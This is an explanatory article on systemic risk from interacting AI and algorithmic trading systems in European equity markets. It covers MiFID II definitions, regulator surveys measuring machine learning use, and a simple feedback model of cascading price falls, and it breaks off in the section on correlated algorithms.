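# Systemic market risk from interacting AI trading systems in European equity markets

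## How shares are traded in Europe and where AI enters

Systemic market risk from interacting AI trading systems is the possibility that trading programs run by different firms, none of them faulty, react to one another in a way that disrupts a market badly enough to harm the wider economy. Trading programs are not new. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national market regulators. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception. More recently, many of these programs have come to contain models learned from data, and researchers are building others around large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

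The main rules for share trading in the EU are in the directive MiFID II. The United Kingdom has its own version, which keeps much of the same wording.

### The order book

Most exchanges trade shares through an order book, a running list of unfilled buy orders (bids) and sell orders (offers) at each price. The typical entry is a limit order, which MiFID II defines as an order to buy or sell at a specified price or better, and for a specified size (text reproduced in ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions*). Better-priced orders trade first. Among orders at the same price, the earliest usually goes first, which is why traders pay for speed. Even a few milliseconds can change a high-frequency trader's profits significantly, according to *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), a study of language models in time-sensitive tasks.

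In an invented example, the lowest offer for a share is €50.02, and the table shows the bids. A fund sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares. A market order trades at once at whatever prices are available.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Sold to the fund's order | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| €49.98 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| €49.95 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| €49.90 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
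| €49.50 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

The order uses up the three best bids and part of the fourth. The fund receives €74,937, a little under €49.96 a share. The best remaining bid is €49.90, so the order has had a price impact of 10 cents, or 0.2%, even though no news about the company has come out. The spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the lowest offer, has widened from 2 cents to 12.

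If every bid had been half as large, the first 1,000 shares of the same order would have used up all the bids down to €49.90, and the last 500 would have sold at €49.50. The best bid would have fallen by 50 cents, five times as far as before. Liquidity means how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and the thinner book has less of it. Ordinary selling can therefore make a price fall sharply if enough buyers have already withdrawn their bids.

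Many of those bids belong to market makers. MiFID II defines a market maker as someone who holds himself out continuously as willing to buy and sell with his own capital, at prices he sets. In the example, a market maker who buys at €50.00 and sells at €50.02 earns 2 cents a share. If the price drops by 50 cents while he is holding 300 shares, he loses €150 and must buy and sell 7,500 shares at the normal spread to earn it back. It is therefore prudent for him to post smaller or lower bids once prices begin to move, but this thins the order book just when somebody wants to sell.

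### Auctions, rival venues and dealers

Besides trading continuously during the day, exchanges hold an auction at the open and another at the close. In each auction, they collect orders for a few minutes and then execute them together at the single price at which the most shares can trade. Funds commonly value their holdings at the closing price, and a good deal of trading takes place at the close. The TRADE's *ESMA launches call for evidence as ‘concerns’ around European equity market structure* puts the closing period's share of liquidity at 18% in 2022 and 19.3% in 2025. Frequent batch auctions work the same way on a smaller scale during the day, and being a microsecond faster matters less in them than in continuous trading.

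The same share also trades in several places at once. A regulated market is a traditional stock exchange. A multilateral trading facility is a rival platform run by an investment firm or an exchange operator. Both bring many buyers and sellers together under fixed rules. A systematic internaliser is an investment firm that regularly executes its clients' orders off-exchange against its own account, so a client who sells shares is selling them to the firm.

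ESMA (2026) measured how trading was divided among these channels between 2022 and 2025. About 75–80% of volume went through venues' order books, and around 85% was "addressable", meaning roughly that other market participants had a chance to trade against it. Those proportions were stable, but continuous trading on open ("lit") order books lost share to closing auctions, batch auctions and systematic internalisers. BETTER FINANCE (2026), a federation of European investor associations, cites ESMA's analysis as showing that continuous trading on the lit books of regulated markets fell from about 35% of turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of systematic internalisers, excluding trades within a corporate group, rose from 5.1% to 10%.

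This shift bears on systemic risk because systematic internalisers, batch auctions and dark pools (venues that do not display their orders) rely on reference prices from lit order books, as BETTER FINANCE (2026) pointed out in its response to ESMA. If the bids in the lit book vanish for a minute, the bad price can spread to trades made elsewhere. ESMA considers that European share markets continue to function well overall, and nothing in the figures contradicts that. However, the figures describe how trading divides up over whole quarters and years, so they do not show how markets would function during a sudden fall lasting minutes.

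### Algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading and machine learning

Algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading (HFT) and machine learning are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets the terms of an order. HFT is trading at high speed with a large number of messages. Machine learning means that a program's rules were learned from data.

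MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. Those parameters include whether to send the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades. ESMA reads the definition broadly. A trader who must approve each order before it is sent is still engaged in algorithmic trading if a program chose the price or size. A program that only alerts the trader to an opportunity is not covered, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade.

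Algorithmic trading is a very wide category. It includes what the Dutch regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), calls execution algorithms, which carry out investment decisions made elsewhere. A common kind splits a pension fund's large order into small pieces over the day, aiming for the average price weighted by trading volume. The category also includes what the AFM calls trading algorithms, which make the investment decisions themselves. The fact that most trading is algorithmic is therefore almost no guide to how much AI it involves.

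High-frequency trading (HFT) is a subset of algorithmic trading. MiFID II lists three characteristics of the technique: infrastructure that minimises delays, such as servers in or near the exchange's own data centre; a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes individual orders without a human; and a high rate of messages during the day, counting orders, quotes and cancellations. The UK definition, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, has the same three elements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) defines a high message rate as an average of at least 2 messages per second in any single instrument on a venue, or at least 4 per second across all instruments there. UK law retains these thresholds. Only liquid instruments count, and in general only a firm's trading for its own account. Over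 an exchange day of eight and a half hours, 2 messages per second comes to about 61,000 messages in one share, which is far more than any human trader could send but not many for a machine.

Neither definition requires a program to use machine learning. A high-frequency program can follow a dozen rules that a trader wrote. Machine-learning models can also trade infrequently, for example by rebalancing a fund once a month.

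### What the program decides

The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* gives the clearest account of where machine learning enters trading. It draws on a 2022 survey of Dutch proprietary trading firms and interviews with their specialists. The AFM defines machine learning as algorithms that use data to improve automatically at a particular task. It calls a trading algorithm "machine learning based" if it uses the output of a machine learning model anywhere, and it separates implicit from explicit use. The firms' answers depended on how the question was worded. A firm that says it does not use machine learning in its trading may well say yes when asked whether a learned model supplies one of its trading parameters, such as a price or a volatility.

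The AFM illustrates implicit use with a trading algorithm of one line:

`if price_1_second_from_now_higher(x) then send_buy_order(x)`

The algorithm's classification depends on how the program works out the condition. Experienced traders might supply a rule of thumb, for instance that a price which has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds will keep rising. Or the firm might train a statistical model on past data, using a thousand measured inputs, to predict "up" or "down". The line of code and the action that follows are the same in both cases, but using the trained model makes the algorithm implicitly machine-learning-based. The AFM concedes that this is debatable, since a new forecasting method may make the program trade very differently even if a programmer sees the same code.

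In an explicit algorithm, the program reads the state of the market and takes whichever action the model ranks best, so the model's role extends beyond a single well-defined step. The programmer specifies the possible actions but does not know in advance which ones the program will take.

Implicit algorithms mostly rely on supervised learning. The developer gives the model many past examples with the right answers, and training adjusts the weight of each input until the model's outputs come close to those answers. The trained model then produces a forecast, usually of a price a very short time ahead. At the firms the AFM studied, such models had hundreds or even thousands of inputs, mostly variations on the quantities in the order book, the recent price trend, volatility, and the imbalance between bids and offers. The programs could take only a few hard-coded actions, such as sending, amending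 or cancelling an order. Because their inputs overlap, competing firms base their forecasts on similar signals. A program's behaviour can also change whenever the firm updates the weights, even if the trading rule stays the same.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, in a simulation or in a real market, and rewards it according to a final objective such as profit. The program learns which actions to take and may not make a forecast at all. The AFM's example is a market maker whose model can place a bid at any of a hundred levels of the order book. In past runs, bids at the fifth-best level contributed most to profit when the book looked as it does now, so the program bids at that level. No one has to write that rule or know why it works. In 2022 none of the firms in the AFM's study used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising.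 The study covered a sample of high-frequency trading firms, mainly market makers and arbitrageurs, and the AFM warned that its findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general and might soon be out of date.

An AI agent built on a language model has even more latitude, because it may choose what to read and what strategy to follow, which designers decide in advance for a supervised model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes such agents as a loop with four parts. The agent takes in news, numbers and charts, stores past experience in a memory, reasons its way to a decision, and turns that decision into orders with a side, a size and a price limit. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) likewise describes a shift from isolated predictions to systems that perceive, reason and act. Most of this literature describes research prototypes,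 and much of it doesn't deal carefully with the practicalities of trading on a real order book. Explicit transaction costs were reported for only 47 of the 80 systems that *Agentic Trading* examined most closely.

In practice, trading firms use AI fairly cautiously. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, based *AI in Trading* (2026) on discussions with its members. They most often cited using AI as an input to a larger trading system, for example to forecast prices or measure liquidity, which corresponds closely to the AFM's implicit type. Some firms also use AI in the system's logic, for example to choose a venue or split an order. As far as FMSB understood, firms were not using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading. FMSB's members have an interest in saying that their existing controls suffice, but the regulator's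 report, AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), similarly found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread". Both documents date from the first four months of 2026, and language models have improved a good deal since.

### Why the fastest traders are not chatbots

Speed explains much of this. STAC, which runs benchmarks for trading technology, measured how long a system from AMD and Exegy took to send the first bit of a simulated order after receiving the last bit of market data it needed. The shortest time was 13.9 nanoseconds, in which light travels about four metres.

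Language models are much slower. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* built a simulated exchange from historical second-by-second data and gave better prices to the agents that answered first. In that simulation, a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, needed 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models. That is at least 50 million times as long as the AMD and Exegy system took, although that system had a far simpler job. Agents that consult several models are slower still. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic systems, puts the total delay of the most widely used one, TradingAgents, at over four minutes per decision, by which time the order book data it used is out of date.

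At present, the programs that send very fast orders and the agents that run on language models are mostly different systems, but they can work together. A language model can score a headline and pass the score to a faster program that places the orders. *Exstill* cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which a model's reading of headlines predicted a share's initial reaction on about 90% of portfolio-days. In the same work, the returns shrank as more traders used such models, a sign that they were making the same trades. A slow agent can also move a price. If it takes four minutes to decide and then sells 1,500 shares into a thin order book, the fast programs will react to its order as they would to any other.

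### When a price fall becomes a systemic matter

The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarises the definition as the risk of a financial disruption that could seriously harm the working of the EU's internal market and the real economy of one member state or the whole EU. The regulation's consolidated text (European Union, 2019) includes markets, products and market infrastructures in the financial system, along with institutions. A systemic disturbance can therefore begin in a share market without any bank failing first.

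The legal definition of systemic risk is still hard to meet. If the invented share falls by 1% and recovers within a minute, the fund has sold at a low price and the buyer has benefited, but the wider economy is unharmed. Even a much larger move may not meet the definition. The AFM describes how, in April 2025, a false post on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of large American companies swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then lost the gain after the White House denied the rumour. The AFM says this demonstrates systemic fragility, with trading models amplifying one another's responses. However, the example does not separate the algorithms' orders from those of people who had read the same post, and a swing that reverses so quickly does not by itself meet the legal definition. The definition requires damage that lasts or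 spreads, for example because the fall forces investors who borrowed against their shares to sell, or because market makers stay away and companies can no longer raise money.

Trading programs that each work as intended can still deepen a price fall when they interact. For example, after a sharp fall, one firm's market-making program might halve the size of its bids to protect the firm's capital, while another firm's program sells to limit a client's losses. Each rule is sensible, and each firm can test its own program and find nothing wrong with it. But when both programs trade in the same order book, a sale that would have lowered the price by 10 cents might lower it by 50, which may be enough to set off the next program. The AFM said in its 2026 report that even where every participant follows sound practices, their models can amplify one another and produce outcomes that none of them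 could foresee or control.

EU rules on testing start with the individual firm, which must test each of its trading strategies before using it. The AFM's earlier study had a similar limit, since by its own description it examined how the algorithms work but not how they might interact in the market. The question for a risk assessment is whether algorithms that each pass their own tests can destabilise the market together.

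## Measuring how much European share trading AI does

No European authority appears to publish a figure for AI's share of equity trading. Regulators have measured how much trading is high-frequency and have separately asked firms whether they use AI. Related official figures range from under 2% to nearly 100%, because some are shares of trades and others are shares of algorithms, firms or the uses of AI that firms report.

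### High-frequency trading as a starting point

HFT comes closest to having an official market share. For ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), 52 trading venues in 24 EU countries supplied quarterly totals of their share trading for 2018 and 2019, divided into HFT, other algorithmic trading and non-algorithmic trading. HFT made up around 60% of the volume, and the split stayed fairly stable. The earlier consultation paper, ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), also covered orders, including those that never led to a trade. HFT accounted for about 50% to 70% of quoted volume.

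ESMA does not seem to have updated these figures since, so the newest EU-wide share for HFT is about seven years old. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) covers turnover up to the end of 2025 but splits it by venue and trading mechanism. Trades by a market maker's program and a fund manager's manual orders therefore fall into the same category if they take place in the same order book.

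The 60% also leaves out trades made outside the venues' order books. These trades made up roughly 20% to 25% of turnover between 2022 and 2025. If HFT still did 60% of the order-book trading and none of the rest, its share of all turnover would be 45% to 48%.

Some trading by computer programs falls outside the official category. ESMA reads MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading as covering only trading on venues, so they do not apply when a systematic internaliser's computers quote prices to clients. In 2021 ESMA saw merit in extending some of the rules to systematic internalisers, but most of the banks and brokers that responded disagreed, arguing that a systematic internaliser's quotes create risks only for the firm itself. Systematic internalisers' share of turnover has since grown, and the HFT figures do not show how they set their prices.

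HFT's share has probably changed since 2019, but the direction is unclear. Continuous trading on lit order books, where speed is most profitable, has lost share. On multilateral trading facilities, it fell from 19.4% of turnover in 2022 to 17.7% in 2025, according to ESMA, and the fall on regulated markets was steeper. Over the same period, frequent batch auctions doubled their share from 3.1% to 6.2%. This shift might have reduced HFT's share, unless HFT firms moved into the auctions too.

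The measured share of HFT firms also depends on whether trading is measured by number of trades or by value. These firms mostly make small trades, so their share is larger by number. The reverse is true of closing auctions, where trades tend to be large. In 2025 they accounted for 19.3% of turnover but only 5.7% of transactions.

Another option is to count firms, since a firm that trades algorithmically must notify its national regulator. Regulators in 18 countries told ESMA of 246 such notifications from firms based there: 81 in Germany, 31 in Spain, 25 in the Netherlands and smaller numbers elsewhere. On the largest venues, 42% to 60% of members had notified the regulator that they used algorithms, compared with fewer than 10% on some regional exchanges.

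These counts are rough. A firm must also notify the regulator of each venue where it uses algorithms, and ESMA's 2020 and 2021 papers both give the total of those notifications as 911. But the 2021 paper cut the German figure from 327 to 288, so its country figures add up to only 872. More importantly, a notification doesn't show how much a firm trades or whether its programs learn from data. Licences don't identify the high-frequency traders either. When ESMA asked, no regulator had licensed a firm solely because it used high-frequency trading, as such firms generally needed a licence for other reasons.

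### Why one study produced both 24% and 43%

Estimates of HFT depend heavily on who counts as a high-frequency trader. Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues at ESMA showed this in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) by applying two methods to the same data. The data covered trading in 100 shares from nine EU countries in May 2013.

One method counted all trading by firms whose main business was high-frequency trading (HFT), and no trading by other firms. The other was based on how long a firm's orders lasted before it changed or cancelled them. If a firm was quick enough in a particular share, its trading in that share counted as HFT, whatever kind of firm it was.

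| How HFT was identified | Share of value traded | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled firms | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Short-lived orders | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| Part from HFT firms | 19% | 25% | 55% |
| Part from investment banks | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Part from other firms | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The last three rows break down the short-lived-orders result and do not always add up exactly because of rounding. Using order lifetimes instead of labels raises the estimate from 24% to 43%, mostly because it includes more trading by investment banks. It removes 5 percentage points of trading by HFT firms that was not fast enough, and adds 22 points from banks and 2 from other firms.

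Suppose a bank's high-frequency desk trades €2 million of a share in a day, while another desk trades €8 million of it for clients at an ordinary pace. Only the €2 million should count as HFT. Labelling whole firms counts none of it, because HFT is not the bank's main business. The lifetime method counts all €10 million if the fast desk's orders are enough to classify the bank as a high-frequency trader in that share. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treated 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound.

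The fastest quarter of the investment banks changed or cancelled orders faster than the median HFT firm. Other ways of identifying HFT have problems too. Counting every firm with a server in the exchange's data centre includes brokers who put their machines there to serve clients. Looking for firms that keep their holdings close to zero all day finds market makers but can miss other fast strategies.

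The 43% for 2013 and the 60% for 2018–2019 were measured differently, so the 17-point gap does not show how much HFT grew. The later figure came from the venues, after MiFID II had introduced a legal definition of HFT based partly on message rates, and it was not limited to 100 shares as the 2013 figure was. The 2013 data also showed that HFT varied widely between venues and was more common in the shares of larger companies, so a different selection of shares would have given a different average even under the same method.

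HFT's share of orders is more relevant than its share of trades to whether liquidity could suddenly disappear, because somebody who needs to sell in a hurry depends on the bids already in the book. In 2013 HFT accounted for 58% to 76% of all orders, far more than its share of value traded. However, the firms labelled as HFT changed or cancelled 40% of their orders in less than 0.2 seconds. A count of orders therefore overstates how much anybody could have sold to these firms, although it does show how much of the order book depended on their programs.

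### Machine learning at Dutch trading firms

None of these figures distinguishes a program that follows a trader's fixed rules from one that uses a trained model. The best evidence on that comes from the AFM's 2022 study. According to *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, the AFM's announcement of the results, the study covered four major proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

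Most of the algorithms were implicit, meaning that a model supplies a forecast and fixed rules determine how to trade on it. The models ranged from linear and logistic regression to neural networks. Logistic regression is a formula that weights its inputs to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the price will rise in the next second. Statisticians used it long before the current wave of AI, but an algorithm that uses it counts towards the 80–100% just as much as one that uses a large neural network. The AFM did not break the figure down by type of model, so it doesn't show how many of the algorithms used anything like the models behind chatbots.

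The models' hundreds or thousands of inputs can also be less varied than they seem, because firms generated many of them by measuring the same thing over different periods, such as the imbalance between bids and offers over the last 1, 10 and 20 microseconds. The most recent data tended to predict best. In options trading, the firms used machine learning less to price orders, but still used it a good deal to set parameters such as volatility.

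The AFM acknowledged that its study left out execution algorithms, such as those that split up pension funds' orders. It also acknowledged that it had examined how individual algorithms worked, but not how they affected one another. Among the risks that other researchers had identified, it listed herding and the possibility that algorithms would amplify a price move by responding to it in the same way. It thought both "not unlikely" because the models used such similar inputs, but it had not tested either. The study therefore provides evidence that machine learning was common at these firms, but not that it made the market less stable.

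A later survey suggests that the four firms were not typical. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that 53% of the 323 firms that answered a questionnaire in the first half of 2025 used AI or planned to within a year. Among proprietary traders, the share was 72%, or 26 out of 36. Of those 26, 65% used AI to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% used it to forecast prices, or about 17 and 16 firms, each a little under half of the 36.

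The remaining ten proprietary traders reported neither using AI nor planning to. Some may be small firms with simple programs, while others may have machine-learning models that they don't think of as AI. Wording had already affected firms' answers in 2022, and the 2025 questionnaire asked about AI in general, mostly through closed questions.

None of the four firms used reinforcement learning for trading in 2022, but that finding may be out of date. In the 2025 survey, 13 of the respondents that used machine learning, or 29%, said they used reinforcement learning. These include fund managers and other types of firm, and the published result does not show whether any of the 13 Dutch firms used the technique for trading.

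AI agents were rarer. Of the 323 firms, 253 had no plans to introduce them in the following twelve months.

### Why ESMA found so little AI in trading

An EU-wide survey appears to show the opposite. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents answers that ESMA and national regulators collected from more than 700 firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in HFT, together 1.6% of the total. Drafting, summarising, data processing and other support tasks were far more common.

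ESMA gives the number of respondents as 728 in one place and 732 in another, while its figures by sector add up to 733 and those by country to 734. The total can therefore only be given as about 730, but the differences are too small to affect any of the percentages.

Where the respondents came from matters much more. Portugal supplied 184 of them and Malta 135, together 43% of the total, while only ten were from Germany and eight from the Netherlands. The pattern is almost the reverse in the notifications of algorithmic trading in ESMA's 2021 review, where Germany and the Netherlands accounted for 106 of the 246 firms, also 43%, and Portugal and Malta for five. ESMA's survey respondents were therefore mostly from countries where few algorithmic traders are based. Amsterdam has an unusually large number of proprietary traders, and 36 of them answered the AFM's 2025 questionnaire, but ESMA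 had only eight Dutch respondents of any kind.

The respondents also came from different lines of business. They included 277 investment managers and 107 banks, as well as credit rating agencies and crowdfunding platforms. Another 264 were investment firms, a legal category that includes advisers and brokers as well as high-frequency traders. Most respondents were small, with 63% reporting fewer than 50 staff. Their size and line of business probably help explain why 45% had no AI in use or development.

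The two results would not have been comparable even with a perfect sample, because ESMA counted uses of AI and the AFM counted algorithms. A firm with 200 trading algorithms, all using machine-learning forecasts, could reasonably report them as a single use, while a bank with one chatbot for its lawyers and another for its salespeople might report two. If all four firms in the AFM's study had answered ESMA's survey, they might have added only a handful of uses to ESMA's count.

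Firms may also have differed in what they counted as AI. ESMA asked about their approach to AI, and a trading firm that has run regressions on order book data for fifteen years may regard that work as ordinary statistics. The total of 836 uses includes 429 in production and 391 in development or experimentation, with no status given for the rest. ESMA did not publish that split for the 13 trading uses.

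ESMA's survey is therefore weak evidence about algorithmic trading, but it is useful on newer kinds of AI. Generative AI featured in 44% of the uses. About 17% involved AI agents, mostly for internal purposes, and firms described 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. These figures fit the AFM's view in April 2026 that agents were not yet trading on a large scale, but the sample largely missed the firms most likely to try trading with agents.

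### Funds that advertise AI

Investment funds own a large part of the shares traded in Europe, and they too can use AI to decide what to buy. For ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), researchers searched 825,000 prospectuses, factsheets and marketing documents from 44,000 funds for mentions of artificial intelligence or machine learning. They then read the matching passages to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that invest in AI companies. Only 145 funds, or 0.3%, said they used AI in their investment process.

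Not all of these existed at the same time. The number on the market rose from 57 at the beginning of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 by the first quarter of 2024. They managed just over €13 billion, and ESMA puts their share of the assets of UCITS, the EU's standard type of retail fund, at about 0.1%. AI appeared to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of the 145, and those funds held 5% of the group's assets, which would be well under €1 billion. Only one fund mentioned using generative AI, to help screen and analyse shares.

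These figures cover only the AI use that funds disclose to investors, which is less than their actual use. ESMA cites survey evidence that 54% of asset managers worldwide use AI in their investment strategies or research, although only 14% regard it as a key part of the process. A fund whose analysts use a language model to summarise company reports has little reason to mention this in its prospectus, so the 145 funds are best understood as the ones that consider AI a selling point.

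When a fund manager decides to sell, a broker's execution algorithm often splits up the order, and this algorithm may use machine learning even if the manager did not. The fund documents do not cover these algorithms, and the AFM's 2022 study excluded them. FMSB's review of AI in trading touches on them, but it draws on discussions with members, which can show what firms do with AI but not how much of the market's trading uses it.

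### What happens if one multiplies the figures

The main results measure quite different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | Volume of shares traded on EU venues | 2018–2019 | About 60% was HFT |
| AFM | Share and futures algorithms at four Dutch firms | 2022 | 80–100% had a machine-learning component |
| AFM | Dutch proprietary trading firms | 2025 | 26 of 36 used AI or planned to |
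| ESMA | Uses of AI that EU firms reported | 2025 | 13 of 836 were in algorithmic trading or HFT |
| ESMA | EU investment funds | 2020–2024 | 145 of 44,000 said they used AI to invest |

Combining the first two rows doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much trading on venues involves machine learning, or even a reliable upper or lower limit. If HFT is 60% of share trading and 80% to 100% of it involves machine learning, the result would be 48% to 60%. With the 2013 estimates of HFT, it would be 19% (80% of 24%) to 43% (100% of 43%).

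The biggest problem is that the AFM's percentage is a share of algorithms, not of trading, and some algorithms trade far more than others. Suppose a firm has ten algorithms, eight of which use machine learning. If the other two do 70% of the firm's trading by value, machine learning is involved in only 30% of its trading, even though 80% of its algorithms use it. It is just as possible that the other two hardly trade, in which case machine learning is involved in nearly all of the firm's trading.

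The calculation also assumes that every high-frequency trader in Europe resembles four large firms in the Netherlands. If those four did a quarter of all HFT and nobody else used machine learning, the lower figure of 48% would fall to 12%. That is an extreme assumption, and the AFM's 2025 survey suggests that quite a few other firms use machine learning. But there is no published figure for the four firms' share of HFT, so the estimate can't be corrected for this.

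Other omissions would raise the estimate. About 40% of the volume in ESMA's data was not HFT, and the calculation counts none of it as AI trading, although some must have come from execution algorithms and funds that use machine learning. Firms may also have adopted more machine learning since 2022, and the HFT figure is even older.

A "share of trading" can mean more than one thing, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. Suppose that programs with machine learning did half of all the buying and half of all the selling, and that buyers and sellers were matched at random. The programs would be on both sides of 25% of trades and on exactly one side of another 50%. It would be correct to say either that they did half of the trading or that they took part in three quarters of the trades.

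Machine-learning forecasts were already standard at some large high-frequency trading firms in 2022, and high-frequency trading makes up a large part of trading on European venues. A substantial amount of European share trading therefore probably involves a learned model at some point, often just to predict the next small price move. There is no comparable evidence that programs that choose their own strategy do more than a very small part of it. The two kinds of trading need separate figures because a risk from many firms using similar forecasts could already exist, while a risk from autonomous agents depends mainly on what firms do next.

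### What transaction reports leave out

Regulators already hold much of the data they would need for a better measurement. MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, requires investment firms to report their completed trades. Each report identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade and, if the firm made the investment decision, the person or algorithm responsible for that decision. The firm assigns each algorithm a code for this purpose. The UK kept the same system when it left the EU.

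In principle, then, a regulator can add up the value of all trades in which an algorithm made the decision. But the reports identify each algorithm only by a code and have no field for whether it uses machine learning, so the regulator cannot tell a program with a dozen handwritten rules from one with a neural network.

The figures in ESMA's 2026 call for evidence come from these transaction reports, which ESMA began receiving in 2022. They show that regulators can calculate EU-wide market shares from millions of individual reports, but only for categories that the reports distinguish. For example, ESMA could not separate closing auctions from the trading that follows at the closing price. The same problem, on a larger scale, makes it difficult to measure trading that uses machine learning.

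Under MiFID II, a firm's home regulator can already request information about the firm's trading algorithms, as ESMA notes in its 2021 review. A regulator could ask each large trading firm which of its codes identify algorithms that use a trained model, and add up the trades under those codes. This would give AI's share of turnover rather than its share of algorithms. No European regulator appears to have published such a figure.

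The result would still have weak points. Firms would need a common definition of AI, or logistic regressions would count at one firm and not at another. A firm may retrain its model every week and keep the same code, so the code would not show that the program's behaviour had changed. If a portfolio manager buys a share because a language model recommended it, the report will normally name the manager rather than the model.

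Transaction reports also contain only completed trades, so they don't show when a market maker's program cancels all its bids as prices start to fall. To see those cancellations, a regulator would need the venues' order records, which also identify the algorithms behind the orders.

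## Tracing how separate algorithms can drive prices down together

A price drop with no news behind it can become much larger if trading programs react to the drop itself. Suppose a pension fund's execution algorithm sells a large holding and the price drops by half a percent. Forecasting models at several firms use the same order book data and predict a further small drop, so the firms' programs sell too. Market makers who have been buying now hold more shares than they want, so their programs lower or cancel their bids, and the next sale moves the price further. Some investors then reach their loss limits and their programs sell as well, which starts another round. Arbitrage programs, which profit from price gaps between markets, then spread the fall to other venues, index futures and exchange-traded funds.

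Whether the fall fades or grows depends mainly on how much selling each drop triggers and how far that selling moves the price.

### A formula for the feedback loop

In *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, Bouchaud (2010) argued that trading itself moves prices more than news does, at least over short and medium periods. He warned of a loop in which volatility widens the spread, which adds to volatility.

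A simple formula shows how such a loop adds up:

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

The number g is the further fall that follows from each 1% fall in price. It equals the selling that a 1% fall triggers multiplied by the price impact.

In an invented example, selling €10 million of a share lowers its price by 0.2%, and each 1% fall triggers €30 million of selling. That selling lowers the price by another 0.6%, so g is 0.6. A first fall of 0.5% then develops as follows.

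| Round | Fall in this round | Selling it triggers | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | €15.0m | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.30% | €9.0m | 0.80% |
| 3 | 0.18% | €5.4m | 0.98% |
| 4 | 0.11% | €3.2m | 1.09% |
| All rounds | 1.25% | €37.5m | 1.25% |

Each round is g = 0.6 times as large as the one before. When g is between 0 and 1, the sum 1 + g + g² + g³ + … equals 1/(1 − g), so here the sum is 2.5. The total fall is therefore 2.5 times the first one, or 1.25%.

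If market makers withdraw half their bids, selling €10 million lowers the price by 0.4%. The selling programs have not changed, but g is now 1.2, so each round is larger than the last: 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.72%, 0.86%. The formula no longer works, because the rounds never add up to a fixed total, and entering 1.2 gives a meaningless result of minus 2.5%.

The total fall is also very sensitive to g when g is just below 1. It is five times the first fall when g is 0.8, and twenty times when g is 0.95. A modest loss of liquidity can therefore add a great deal to the fall in a market where programs already sell heavily as prices drop, but very little elsewhere.

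Real cascades stop because of several factors the formula leaves out. Sellers eventually run out of shares. If the programs in the example together own €60 million of the share, their selling can lower the price by at most 2.4%, even with the doubled impact, which limits the total fall to 2.9%. Price impact also tends to grow more slowly than the size of an order. Under a common rule of thumb, impact rises with the square root of the amount sold, so four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. New orders refill the book if the selling pauses, and exchanges can halt trading.

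Buyers matter most. If bargain hunters buy €10 million of the share for every 1% it falls, net selling is only €20 million and g is 0.4, so the total fall is 0.83%. With the doubled impact, g is 0.8 and the total fall is 2.5%. These buyers make little difference in the liquid market, but they prevent a runaway fall in the thin one if they arrive in time.

### Why it matters that algorithms act alike

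The formula takes the size of the first fall as given. The likely size of that fall depends on whether algorithms tend to trade in the same direction at the same time.

Suppose N algorithms each have net orders (purchases minus sales) that vary from minute to minute with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of their typical size. If the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their combined orders is:

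Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The first part, Nσ², comes from the algorithms' individual variations, and the rest comes from pairs of algorithms varying together. Each algorithm can pair with N − 1 others, so with 20 algorithms there are 20 individual terms but 380 pair terms, counting each pair in both directions. A small correlation can therefore have a large effect.

If 20 algorithms trade independently and each one's net orders have a standard deviation of €1 million, the standard deviation of their combined net orders is about €4.5 million, because most purchases and sales cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of algorithms, it rises to €7.6 million, and with a correlation of 0.5, to €14.5 million. If all 20 always placed the same orders, it would be €20 million.

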